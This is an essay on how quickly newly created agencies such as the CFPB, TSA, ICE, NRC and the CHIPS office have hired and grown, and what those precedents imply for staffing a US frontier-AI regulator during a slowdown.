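# How fast a newly created government agency can grow, and what that implies for an AI regulator

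## What limits the growth of a new agency

After a law creates a government agency, the agency still needs staff, money, internal rules and enough people who already know the work to teach everyone else before it can do its main job. These arrive at different speeds. The US Congress has created many agencies, including the Transportation Security Administration, to screen airline passengers after the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security a year later, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lenders, after the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test or regulate frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

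If governments slowed frontier AI development now for one to three years, how large a competent regulator could they build in that time? In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) followed with domestic options that need very different amounts of government. A temporary pause on improving models could start almost at once. Companies might have to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. Requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to openly published safety research would take auditors with extensive access inside the companies. A legal limit on risk, which Lifland and colleagues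 consider the ideal regime, would need an ecosystem of risk assessors, and they warn that it may be hard to run competently. A slowdown can therefore begin before its regulator exists, but it can't go much beyond a blunt pause until someone has assembled the necessary staff.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three congressional bills that would each create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator set bounds on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. That is rather little time to recruit the evaluators, although Hashim and colleagues call it a very long wait given the pace of AI.

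### Measuring growth

An agency's stand-up is the period from its legal creation until it can do its main job. Net growth is hires minus departures, as a share of staff at the start of the period being measured. Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a year, and it increases the number of hires an agency needs in order to grow. For example, an agency of 500 people with 10% attrition has to hire 250 people to grow by 40% in a year, including 50 to replace those who leave. Doubling time is how long staff numbers take to double at a constant rate of net growth. For a yearly rate *g*, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives one year at 100% growth and about two years at 41%.

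In practice, a new agency gets its legal existence, its staff and its working capacity at different times. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) on 21 July 2010, but the bureau took over consumer-protection powers from six older agencies only a year later. According to the CFPB's *Financial Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2014), it had 663 employees when the fiscal year ended in September 2011, and three years later it still had fewer staff than it thought it needed to carry out its legal duties.

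Headcount is also an uncertain guide to how much an agency can do. The bureau's staff grew by 38% in fiscal 2013. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the number of consumer complaints the bureau handled rose faster that year, from 74,000 to 144,000. But it also reported that investigating a complaint still took 78 days, the same as the year before, against a target of 45.

Percentage growth can also mislead when an agency starts with almost no staff. Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Staff Levels Jump 46 Percent, Bureau's Financial Report Reveals* (2012) appeared in November 2012, and its *CFPB Staffing Up 2200% Over Two Years as Young Agency Ramps Up* (2014) followed fourteen months later. Annual growth had slowed from 46% to 38%, but a reader of both headlines would conclude that it had sped up sharply. The 2200% figure compares the 1,335 employees of September 2013 with the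 58 of October 2010, a span of three fiscal years, not two, and it is so large because the starting number was tiny. From September 2011, when the agency had 663 employees, staff grew 101% over the next two years.

The table shows the whole series. The 2015 headcount comes from FinTech Futures' *CFPB Staffing, Fines up in Fiscal 2015* (2015). The growth rates and doubling times follow from the headcounts.

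| End of fiscal year | Staff | Net additions | Net growth | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58 | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 663 | 605 | 1,043% | 3.4 months |
| 2012 | 970 | 307 | 46% | 1.8 years |
| 2013 | 1,335 | 365 | 38% | 2.2 years |
| 2014 | 1,443 | 108 | 8% | 8.9 years |
| 2015 | 1,529 | 86 | 6% | 12 years |

If the bureau had kept growing at its launch-year rate, it would have employed nearly 87,000 people by September 2013. Growth in the launch year is a poor guide to what an agency can sustain, so forecasts of an AI regulator's size should start from the rates in later years. The number of people added each year also matters, since the bureau added more people in 2013 than in 2012 even though its growth rate fell.

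### Four ceilings

The CFPB had more money available than it used in its early years. The bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap. In fiscal 2011 it requested $162 million against a cap of $498 million, and in 2012 $343 million against $548 million. Even in 2014, when growth had slowed to 8%, it left $74 million unused. Some of this restraint may have been political, since spending up to the cap could have given the bureau's opponents in Congress grounds to attack it. Still, the early gap is what one would expect if the bureau could not hire any faster. Four other limits matter at least as much as the budget.

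A new agency needs people who can do the job, would accept the pay and meet legal conditions such as citizenship. For AI work, few people meet all three conditions, and most of them work elsewhere. The legal think tank LawAI interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and non-profits for *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which places the vast majority of American AI security expertise outside government. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, can employ only EU citizens. In 2025 it was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn $1 million or more.

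An agency with willing candidates may still be slow to bring them in because of its time-to-hire, the number of days between the decision to fill a post and the new employee's first day. LawAI found that even the US government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. In a one-year slowdown, someone whose post opened on the first day might work for only half of it. If they first needed a clearance that took a year, the slowdown would end before they started. Delay also lowers yield, the share of applicants who end up in a job. An expert on EU policy told Transformer that candidates for the EU AI Office took other jobs while they waited. Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to tell a strong candidate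 from a weak one.

Experienced staff also have to train and supervise new recruits, which takes time from their own work and limits how fast an agency can grow. Economists call this limit the Penrose effect, after Edith Penrose, who argued in the 1950s that the limited capacity of experienced managers caps how fast a firm can grow. A newcomer here means an employee who still needs regular help from experienced colleagues. In its launch year, the CFPB added more than ten people for each one it had at the start. The following year, it added fewer than one for every two. These ratios are a rough guide to the number of newcomers, because they leave out recruits who replaced departing staff and include recruits who already knew bank supervision. The ratio an agency can sustain depends mainly on how long newcomers take to become able to help the next ones.

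A new agency needs political support that lasts beyond its founding. CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, shows that an agency can be assigned ambitious work without matching support. The think tank IFP put the centre's budget at about $15 million for fiscal 2026 and estimated that it needed at least $84 million a year for the tasks the administration had given it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Office of Rep. Obernolte's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* summarises a draft bill in Congress that would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, but an authorisation only permits a later Congress to provide the money. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as a "tiny" division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), drawing on the same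 Associated Press investigation, described a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office. A shortage of applicants or trainers slows an agency's growth, but a change of political mood can shrink the agency or take away its independence without cutting staff.

The lowest of these ceilings sets the pace, and which one is lowest changes as the agency grows. Suppose an agency starts with 50 experienced employees, each of whom can train one newcomer a year. Its hiring office can complete 120 appointments a year, 300 suitable people a year would accept an offer, and nobody leaves. In the first year training is the limit, so the agency can absorb 50 recruits. By the second year those recruits can also train newcomers, so it can absorb 100. In the third year its 200 staff could train 200 more, but the hiring office can appoint only 120. If the hiring office triples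 its capacity for the fourth year, the supply of suitable people becomes the limit, at 300.

The example is simpler than any real agency, but it shows why remedies have to come in the right order. Faster hiring in the first year would have brought in people whom nobody had time to train. Higher pay, the usual remedy for a shortage of candidates, would not have raised headcount before the fourth year, though it might have attracted better recruits. In a real agency, it can be hard to tell what limited growth, even afterwards. The CFPB's growth fell to 8% in 2014, when it considered itself short of staff and was below its funding cap. The published totals do not show whether the constraint was applicants, procedures, managers or caution about Congress.

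### The staff an AI regulator would need

Model evaluators would be central to the work. They design tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and run them on each new model. This takes judgement. IFP explains that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to bring out its full abilities, then search hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

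Security specialists would check whether companies can protect their models from theft and tampering, and would protect whatever the regulator itself holds. Inspectors would work on site. Lifland and colleagues propose that they verify how a company divides its computing power, and the most demanding version of the proposals would also require them to recognise when staff are using a model to automate AI research. The regulator would need lawyers to write rules and defend them in court, especially if it can impose the civil penalties promised in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Operations staff would run recruitment, payroll, purchasing, computer systems and secure premises. They are easy to leave out of a plan, but they have to arrive early because nobody else can start work without them.

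Evaluators and security specialists are scarce. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that METR, a leading non-profit evaluator, employs 30 people to cover a fairly narrow set of risks. Other government policies draw on the same pool. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Inspectors are scarce because hardly anyone has done the job before. Some of the work resembles financial audit or nuclear inspection, so an agency could probably train people from those fields, though this would take up its experienced staff's time. Governments already employ many lawyers and administrators, so the hiring process is more likely than a shortage of candidates to limit how quickly an agency can recruit them.

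IFP priced the four main workstreams of a well-equipped US testing centre at $52 million, which would pay for roughly 150 technical employees at its figure of about $350,000 each, including overheads. It then assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. A regulator would need more non-technical staff for each technical employee, because a testing centre neither inspects companies nor takes them to court. The CFPB had 16% of its posts in operations in 2014, even without counting its complaint handlers. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no regulatory powers, about 90 of some 250 employees were technical in August 2025, according to figures obtained by Transformer, although AISI may define "technical" more narrowly than IFP does. At AISI's proportions, a regulator of 500 would need about 180 technical staff, six times METR's headcount, and without them it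 could not test models even if it filled the other 320 posts.

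## Hiring large numbers of generalist staff

Many of the other 320 posts would be ordinary government jobs, which an agency can fill quickly and in bulk. The TSA did this in 2002, and Government Executive's *TSA Testbed* calls it the largest peacetime hiring effort in history. US immigration enforcement agencies have since attempted similar hiring drives. The 2017 attempt failed, and the one that began in 2025 brought in thousands of officers with much less training than their predecessors.

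### The TSA's first year

Congress created the TSA on 19 November 2001. The agency had one year to replace the private contractors who screened passengers at 429 airports with federal employees, and until 31 December 2002 to hire baggage screeners. It started with 12 employees, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration’s Management Controls* (2005). Executives on loan from companies and other agencies filled many senior roles, and those from companies had little or no experience with federal purchasing.

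Twelve people could not assess tens of thousands of candidates, so in February 2002 the TSA hired a contractor, NCS Pearson, to do it. Government Executive's *Screening the Screeners* (2003) describes the early steps. People applied through the jobs website Monster.com. Automated tools and retired federal personnel specialists picked out likely candidates, and a call centre invited them to an assessment centre for three computer tests and an interview. Those who passed went straight to physical and medical tests, since the process was meant to take a single day. The TSA then made offers conditional on a background check.

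TSA credits Elizabeth Kolmstetter, an organisational psychologist who joined in January 2002, with leading the work to develop and validate the skill standards and selection system. Government Executive reports that the finished hiring process took six weeks, compared with three to six months for a typical federal job. People worked 16-hour days, seven days a week, to get the workforce in place.

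The TSA hired screeners slowly for most of its first year, then sped up sharply. *Aviation Security* (Dillingham 2002), GAO's testimony to the Senate that July, reports that the TSA had hired 2,475 passenger screeners by 13 July, out of an estimated 33,000. It had filled 7.5% of the posts in almost two-thirds of its year. The Transportation Department's inspector general calculated that it would now have to hire 7,600 a month. By 31 December it had hired 56,267 passenger and baggage screeners, or about 9,600 a month from mid-July.

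A linear projection from the July figure would have given about 4,300 screeners by the end of the year. The delay came mostly from preparation. NCS Pearson could not open assessment centres without a schedule of airports, which it did not receive until 14 June because the TSA was still redesigning checkpoints and installing equipment. Once the centres were running, NCS Pearson qualified 129,000 people in about 13 weeks.

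### How many candidates it took

NCS Pearson had expected to assess 35,000 people to find 30,000 screeners. The table compares that plan with the outcome. The ratios and unit costs are calculated from the inspector general's totals.

| | Contractor's plan, February 2002 | Outcome, December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 35,000 | about 328,000 |
| People qualified | 30,000 | about 129,000 |
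| People hired | 30,000 | 56,267 |
| Share of those assessed who qualified | 86% | 39% |
| Share of those assessed whom the TSA hired | 86% | 17% |
| Contract cost | $104 million | $741 million |
| Cost per person assessed | $2,970 | $2,260 |
| Cost per person hired | $3,470 | $13,170 |

The true yield was lower than 17%, because these figures start with people who had already passed the online screening. But most of the qualified candidates who didn't get a job had not failed anything. The TSA wanted a reserve, which it called a ready pool, to replace screeners who quit, were dismissed or failed their on-the-job training. The pool ended up larger than the workforce. It let the agency put replacements into training immediately, but left tens of thousands of people waiting for jobs they might never get.

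The contractor assessed more than nine times as many people as it had planned because three quantities were each roughly double what the plan assumed. The TSA hired 1.9 times as many screeners as planned. It qualified 2.3 people for each one it hired, whereas the plan included no reserve. Finding one qualified person took 2.5 assessments instead of the planned 1.2. Because such errors multiply, moderate errors in an agency's estimates of its size, reserve and pass rate can make its estimate of the work of recruitment wrong by an order of magnitude.

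### From $104 million to $741 million

When the TSA asked for bids, it did not know how many screeners it needed, so it told bidders to assume between 28,000 and 50,000 or more. Later staffing models ranged from 60,000 to 90,000, and the agency did not settle on a number, about 58,000, until June. This uncertainty kept it from negotiating a fixed price, so it signed a contract that paid for hours worked, which put most of the risk of rising costs on the government.

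Within a month of signing its contract with NCS Pearson, the TSA decided that candidates should be within two hours' drive of an assessment centre, although it had chosen the company partly for its existing network of test centres. NCS Pearson set up about 150 temporary centres, sometimes with only a few days to find a site, and billed $435 million for them. The best-known, at a resort in Telluride, Colorado, cost nearly $40,000 per person hired. The airport schedule also kept changing, with an average delay of about a month. The TSA raised its staffing requirements by 18% at larger airports and cut them by 56% at smaller ones after recruitment planning had begun.

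The TSA had only one contracting officer to supervise the work when it signed the contract, and that person was also responsible for several other large contracts. The agency knew by April 2002 that the bill could reach $542 million, but its managers told NCS Pearson to continue without approved funding. The contracting officer did not formally approve the change of plan until 6 September. Defence Department auditors later identified $298 million of costs that lacked adequate documentation. The two sides settled in December 2004 at $741 million, $144 million less than NCS Pearson had invoiced.

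The DHS Office of Inspector General blames poor planning and management for part of the increase, and the record supports that. But the cost per person assessed was about a quarter lower than in the original plan, so the rise in the number of people assessed is enough to account for the whole overrun. Existing centres might still have assessed the same number of people for less than the temporary centres did, but the inspector general found no way to estimate what that would have cost.

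The TSA met the deadline, and a delay would have prolonged weak screening. According to Dillingham, screeners at 32 of the largest airports had missed fake weapons and explosives in almost a quarter of recent covert tests. Between February and July 2002, the discovery of weapons on passengers who had already passed security led to evacuations at 124 airports. The $637 million overrun was about 9% of the $6.8 billion the TSA sought for fiscal 2002, and a government might reasonably pay that much to fix such a problem a year sooner.

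On a less flattering reading, the TSA used money to hire quickly and gave up control of how its contractor spent it. The hiring total also does not show whether the new screeners caught more weapons than the old ones. Recruitment continued after 2002 because the agency had to replace people who left, and its next recruitment contractor complained that attrition at individual airports was too unpredictable to plan for. The TSA had 73 contracting staff by January 2005, but it would have benefited more from them three years earlier.

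### The surge that failed in 2017

In January 2017 President Trump ordered Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, to hire 10,000 officers, and the Border Patrol to hire 5,000 agents. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general doubted the plan from the start. Government Executive's *There's No Proven Need for Trump's Mandated Hiring Spree at Homeland Security* (2017) reports that neither agency could show what the new staff were for or had an adequate plan to deploy them.

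The inspector general also estimated that, at current rates of hiring and attrition, ICE would need 500,000 applicants to hire 10,000 officers, and the Border Patrol would need 750,000 to hire 5,000 agents (Breisblatt, 2017, *Government Watchdog Questions Need for More ICE and Border Patrol Personnel*). That is 50 applicants per officer and 150 per agent, with 1.2% of all applicants hired. According to the Washington Times (2017), ICE would also need 6,500 more technical and operations staff to support the new officers, about two for every three officers, and the Border Patrol's parent agency would need 3,000.

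Strict tests explain only part of the Border Patrol's low yield. The American Immigration Council's *Spike in Corruption Followed Last Hiring Surge at CBP and ICE* lists failure rates of 50% on the written test, 15% at the oral hiring board, 25% on the medical, 15% on the fitness test, 56% on the background check and two-thirds on the polygraph. If every applicant went through each stage in turn, about one in 25 would pass them all. The inspector general's estimate implies one hire per 150 applicants. The figures may not all describe the same group of applicants, but a gap that wide suggests that most of the missing candidates dropped out, never turned up or were ineligible. A faster process could keep some of those people without lowering any standard.

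The surge barely began, and ICE hired half as many deportation officers in 2017 as in the previous year. Government Executive's *New Deportation Officer Hires Dropped in Half in Trump’s First Year* (2018) reports that ICE received 11,460 applications and hired about 3% of the applicants. Hiring one officer took 173 days on average, even after a 23% improvement. That many applications would be enough to fill a few hundred vacancies, but not 10,000. An ICE personnel official told auditors in January 2018 that the agency did not have enough candidates. The Border Patrol was losing agents. It was 1,805 agents short of its authorised strength in April 2017 and about 2,003 short the following January, not counting the 5,000 extra posts.

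Even with more applicants, training capacity would soon have limited hiring. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Training Needs for Hiring 15,000 Border Patrol Agents and Immigration Officers* (2018) found that the federal law enforcement academies were over capacity before the surge had started. ICE's course for deportation officers, which then took 20 weeks, produced 134 graduates in fiscal 2017. Congress had not approved a $63 million request for new training facilities, and the department pushed its hiring targets back to 2019 and beyond. The Border Patrol's parent agency also signed a contract to outsource recruitment at about $40,000 per new agent, roughly three times what the TSA had paid per screener, without adjusting for inflation.

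### The surge of 2025 and 2026

The hiring attempt that began in 2025 was funded by a July 2025 law that gave ICE about $75 billion. The agency set aside more than $8 billion to hire and train up to 10,000 deportation officers by fiscal 2029. In January 2026 it announced that it had already added more than 12,000 officers and agents to a workforce of about 10,000 (*ICE Hiring Surge Triggers Capitol Hill Concerns Over Training Standards*, 2026).

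In December 2026 the department's inspector general published an audit covering only deportation officers, which gives a lower but more informative count. *ICE cut deportation officer training by up to 45 per cent* (YAC News, 2026) summarises it. ICE hired 7,405 deportation officers between July 2025 and June 2026, compared with 438 in fiscal 2024. By June, 5,875 had graduated from training and 1,094, or 15%, had left the programme. Even counting only graduates, the expansion was very fast. The audit's percentages imply an active force of about 9,800 deportation officers, of whom only some 4,000 had trained under the old rules.

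ICE got around the shortage of academy places by shortening its training and moving some of it online. It rewrote the course for recruits with no police experience four times, cutting it from 72 days and 543 hours to 42 days and 297.5 hours. It reduced training in firearms, use of force, arrest procedure and the legal limits of an officer's authority, among other subjects. Recruits began receiving the reduced training in August 2025, three months before ICE approved a revised curriculum. Recruits with police experience had previously attended a 29-day course in person, but ICE moved them to an online one. MPR News' *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with steep cuts to officer training* (2026) reports that the vast majority finished the online course in under ten days, five people finished it in under two hours, and one recruit needed 32 attempts to pass.

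By a rough calculation, money and priority produced a real increase in trained officers, and shorter training accounted for most of the rest of the growth. According to YAC News, the shortened academy had produced 2,253 graduates by the middle of 2026, and the online course another 3,516. Under the old rules, the two groups would have needed about 264,000 trainee-days at the academy. They used about 100,000, because the shortened course averaged 45 days and the online course took no academy time. With the same mix of recruits, that academy time would have trained about 2,200 officers to the old standard, which is still five times the number ICE hired in fiscal 2024.

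The auditors found no sign that anyone had analysed the effects of the cuts beforehand. ABC News' *ICE loosened training standards for thousands of officers, internal watchdog finds* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the shorter course "weakened officer readiness", and reports that ICE's then deputy director had dictated the reductions. Exams also became easier. A memorandum from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office says ICE replaced graded practical exercises, including one in deciding when to shoot, mainly with open-book multiple-choice tests. When a former ICE instructor told a congressional hearing that the department had dismantled the training programme, the department denied having reduced training at all. In March, records described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE training was slashed, records show, corroborating whistleblower claims* (2026) contradicted that denial.

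The evidence on vetting is less settled. The Journal reports that in August 2025 an official who oversaw background checks complained to the inspector general that ICE was making final job offers before taking fingerprints, verifying identities or checking credit records. The TSA, by contrast, had made its offers conditional on the checks. *Trump’s Push to Hire 12,000 ICE Officers ‘Weakened Readiness’* (Hanson, 2026) describes a review of public records on more than 40 recent hires, which found that some had started work before their checks were complete. The sample is small, and reporters may have picked it because the cases looked bad. The inspector general was still auditing the vetting in September, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

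The department announced that ICE had arrested and deported more people in the last fiscal year than in any other since its creation. But ICE has had to restore some of the training it cut. It brought back a course of about 72 days for classes starting from July 2026 and promised further training to everyone who had taken the short course. In December the homeland security secretary said that about 60% of them had completed the further training and that the rest were working alongside experienced officers. If he meant all 5,769 graduates of the two shortened courses, the rest would number about 2,300, with only about 4,000 officers from before the cuts to supervise them.

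### Which jobs an agency can fill this way

Airport screening suited mass hiring for three reasons. Plenty of people could do the job and wanted it, even though Government Executive calls it relatively tedious and low-paid. Standard tests could sort applicants in a day, without an interviewer who knew aviation security. Training was short enough that the TSA planned to recruit and train most of its passenger screeners in the four months before the November deadline. The deportation officer's job meets the first condition and partly meets the second. It doesn't meet the third, because officers who carry guns and make legal decisions about people's liberty need longer training, and training is where ICE's surge went wrong.

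An AI regulator would need some generalist staff like the TSA's, for payroll, purchasing, record-keeping and the first check of companies' filings. The number of applicants it would need is manageable, even if generalists could fill all 320 non-technical posts in a regulator of 500. That figure is too high, since the posts include lawyers and inspectors. At the TSA's rate, the regulator would have to assess about 1,900 people to fill all 320. If only 2% of applicants were hired, as was estimated for ICE in 2017, it would need 16,000 applicants, not many more than ICE attracted that year for a single occupation.

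Time-to-hire would matter more than the supply of people. The TSA's six weeks and ICE's 173 days differ by more than four months, which is over a third of a one-year slowdown. To hire as quickly as the TSA, a regulator would need to decide how many staff it needed, write its tests and hire a few good contracting officers before it advertised any jobs. It could do much of that while Congress was still debating the bill.

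Model evaluators meet none of the three conditions. Few people can do the work, an outside recruitment firm could not reliably recognise them, and a one-day computer test might screen out weak programmers but would reveal little about a candidate's judgement.

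## Recruiting scarce technical experts

In the mid-2000s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, faced a shortage of experts much like the one an AI regulator would face now. Advertising jobs cannot enlarge the pool of candidates in a shortage like that within a year or two. According to GAO's *Human Capital* (2007), American universities awarded fewer than 700 degrees a year in nuclear engineering and health physics, two fields the NRC depended on. Only about 60% of new nuclear engineering graduates went straight into civilian US jobs. Non-citizens, whom the NRC generally did not hire for such work, earned 47% of the doctorates.

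Most federal agencies have also been poor at picking out experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) reports that 90% of publicly advertised competitive jobs relied only on applicants' self-ratings and a résumé check by personnel staff. Applicants who exaggerate do well under that system. Experts can write better tests and ask better questions, but they have other work, so a shortage of experts slows the hiring of more. At the NRC, heavy workloads left technical staff little time to write job announcements and interview candidates, according to GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (2007).

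Many good candidates work for the companies the agency regulates. About 60 of the NRC's mid-career recruits received a recruitment bonus in fiscal 2006, and at least 90% of them came from the private sector, many from nuclear plants and reactor manufacturers. US law bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so an AI evaluator who kept shares in a former employer could not test its models. Only a few companies build frontier models, and an evaluator who could not work on one of them would be much less useful. Most recruits from those companies would therefore have to sell their shares, and some would forfeit unvested shares.

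### From approved post to first day

Since October 2025, a committee in each US federal agency has had to approve every vacancy before recruitment starts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the steps that follow. Managers define the job's duties and required skills, and personnel staff advertise it on a government website. Applicants for all but the most junior posts answer four essay questions, including one on how they would advance the president's executive orders. Personnel staff remove ineligible applicants, such as most non-citizens, then assess and rank the rest. Since May 2025, staff have had to use at least one technical or alternative assessment and can no longer rank people by applicants' self-ratings. A manager interviews the best candidates and makes an offer. Security checks come next,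 often while the candidate works out a notice period.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, federal agencies take an average of 55 days to get from a hiring request to an accepted offer, and the employee starts 46 days later. The total of 101 days exceeds the 80-day goal set by the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency. FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* reports that the average rose by four days between fiscal 2021 and 2023. In fiscal 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) took about 103 days to fill jobs in fields such as contracting and information technology, according to the GAO Office of Inspector General.

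These figures predate the 2025 rules, which could move the average either way. Approval committees add a step, and a technical test takes longer to prepare than a questionnaire. But the rules encourage agencies to share lists of candidates whom one of them has already assessed, which would save the others most of the work. Attracting people to federal jobs may also have become harder. Fortune (2026) reports that 386,826 people left the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026, while about 122,000 joined, a 55% drop in recruits.

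The average hiring time greatly understates the wait for an evaluator who needs a high-level clearance, because LawAI estimates that the clearance alone takes longer than all the other hiring steps combined.

### What direct hire can shorten

Direct-hire authority lets an agency appoint any qualified applicant without ranking applicants or giving preference to military veterans. The agency still has to advertise the job and check qualifications. The authority saves time in the middle of the first 55 days, but it doesn't shorten the time managers take to define the job, the time candidates take to decide, or the last 46 days.

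Having experts assess candidates mainly improves the choice of whom to hire. It can also save time, because a manager who receives a list of unqualified candidates may have to start again. If several managers hire from the same list, the experts need to assess the candidates only once.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, shows how much an exemption from the usual hiring rules can achieve. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress raised the SEC's budget by 45% for fiscal 2003, and the agency created 842 posts. It was already struggling to fill an earlier batch of 125. Accounting Today's *Oxley, Baker Introduce Bill to Speed SEC Hiring* reports that by January 2003 the SEC had filled nearly all the new posts for lawyers in that earlier batch but less than 40% of those for accountants. It could hire lawyers outside the competitive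 civil-service rules, but not accountants. The difference looked like strong evidence against the rules, and later that year Congress gave accountants, economists and examiners a similar exemption.

The exemption made hiring faster, but the SEC still could not find enough accountants. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004) counts 782 vacancies in September 2003, about one post in five, and 454 the following March. By then, regional offices had filled 210 of their 294 vacancies, but the division that reviews companies' financial disclosures, which mainly needed accountants, had filled only 56 of 193. Officials blamed competition from a new board that oversees auditors and from companies, which needed accountants to comply with the same 2002 law that had expanded the SEC's work. An AI law could create similar competition if it made companies hire safety auditors while the regulator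 was looking for evaluators.

The SEC ended fiscal 2003 with $120 million it had been unable to spend, partly because Congress did not approve the budget until February, five months into the fiscal year (Government Executive, *SEC to return part of its 2003 appropriations*, 2003). Until then the agency could not plan a large hiring drive.

Exemption from the competitive hiring rules does not guarantee speed either. The NRC is legally exempt but chooses to run its own competitive process. It took an average of 148 days to hire someone in fiscal 2023, which placed it 23rd of 24 mid-sized agencies. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) attributes the delay to a cumbersome process and too few support staff in the personnel office. The 148-day average is uncertain because the commission had recorded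 hiring times for only about 65% of its external recruits.

### The nuclear regulator's expansion

A 2005 energy law offered incentives for new nuclear plants, and the NRC soon expected about 20 applications to build reactors. It planned to grow from about 3,100 employees to nearly 4,000 by 2010. Government Executive's *Nuclear agency goes on hiring spree* (2006) gave an earlier target date of early 2008.

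Most of the figures below come from GAO. The 2007 hiring figure comes from Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC's Chairman Says Safety Culture Is Improving* (2008), and the 2005 headcount is calculated from 2006 hires and departures.

| Fiscal year | Hires | Departures | Staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | – | 146 | 2,928 |
| 2003 | – | 149 | – |
| 2004 | – | 161 | 3,110 |
| 2005 | – | 189 | about 3,180 |
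| 2006 | 371 | 205 | 3,347 |
| 2007 | 441 | – | 3,536 (August) |

The commission beat its hiring targets in 2006 and 2007, but its staff grew by only 5% to 6% a year because about half the recruits replaced people who had left. It might have been able to grow faster, since its plan did not require growth much above this rate, but even this pace caused problems throughout the organisation.

The commission aimed to send offer letters within 45 days of closing a job announcement. It met that target about two-thirds of the time in 2006, but about 65 letters took at least 100 days. About 145 other people it recruited that year did not start until the following year. Headquarters ran out of office space, and training classes began six months late while the commission waited for more space. The commission also had to work under the previous year's budget until February 2007, which held back hiring.

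The NRC's background investigations rose from 925 in fiscal 2005 to 1,593 in 2008. The commission moved security staff onto new recruits and used waivers that let people start work before their full clearance came through. That kept recruitment going, but a backlog of other cases built up. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Personnel Security Clearance Program* describes a backlog of 1,121 cases in January 2009, mostly for contractors and employees of the companies the commission regulated.

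New employees were also slow to become useful. Managers told GAO that most needed one to several years of training and experience before they could do their jobs fully. Mid-career recruits, who made up 54% of the 2006 intake, typically needed less than graduates. Many recruits went through a qualification programme that ended with a test before an oral board. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Training and Development Program* (2008) found that staff in regional offices had trouble getting places on the necessary courses, which delayed their qualification. In 2006 the commission filled about 55 gaps in critical skills but identified 115 new ones.

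The NRC's new-reactor staff grew much faster. In August 2006 fewer than 100 people worked on new reactors, some part-time. A year later the new-reactor office had about 350 staff, mainly because the commission moved people from its existing reactor office. It still had critical vacancies, and its managers worried about finding enough project managers, structural engineers and specialists in digital control systems. A completely new AI regulator would have no existing office from which to transfer staff.

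The commission later shrank to 2,640 employees because of years of tight budgets, and in fiscal 2023 it tried to expand again. It aimed to hire 400 people but hired 281, while 199 left, so it grew by 3%. By its records, 161 candidates declined offers. If every other offer led to one of the 281 hires, candidates declined 36% of offers. The commission cannot tell how many declined because they got tired of waiting, since half the records give no useful reason.

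### The CHIPS office

The Commerce Department hired much faster after the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which gave it $50 billion to support the American semiconductor industry. This may be the closest precedent for an AI regulator, since the bills now in Congress would put the regulator in the same department. Commerce set up two offices inside its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one to award manufacturing subsidies and one to run research programmes.

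The first leaders of the Commerce Department's two CHIPS offices took charge in September 2022. The offices had 149 hires by 11 September 2023, against a goal of 135 by the end of that month, and 187 by mid-January 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *NIST Surpassed Hiring Goals for CHIPS* (2024) also counted 97 vacancies in January, which means the offices had filled about two-thirds of their planned posts. The subsidy office had filled 76% of its posts. The research office had filled only 47%, partly because Commerce did not announce that office's permanent leadership team until June 2023. In both offices, leaders decided which jobs they needed only after they were appointed.

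Congress had provided several ways around the usual hiring process. One special authority allowed NIST to appoint 25 scientific, engineering and professional staff. Others allowed direct hiring for a wider range of jobs, including temporary ones. When NIST advertised for a chief risk officer, candidates could apply by emailing a résumé. The post could last up to four years and pay more than the ordinary scale, but the successful candidate still had to qualify for a Top Secret clearance.

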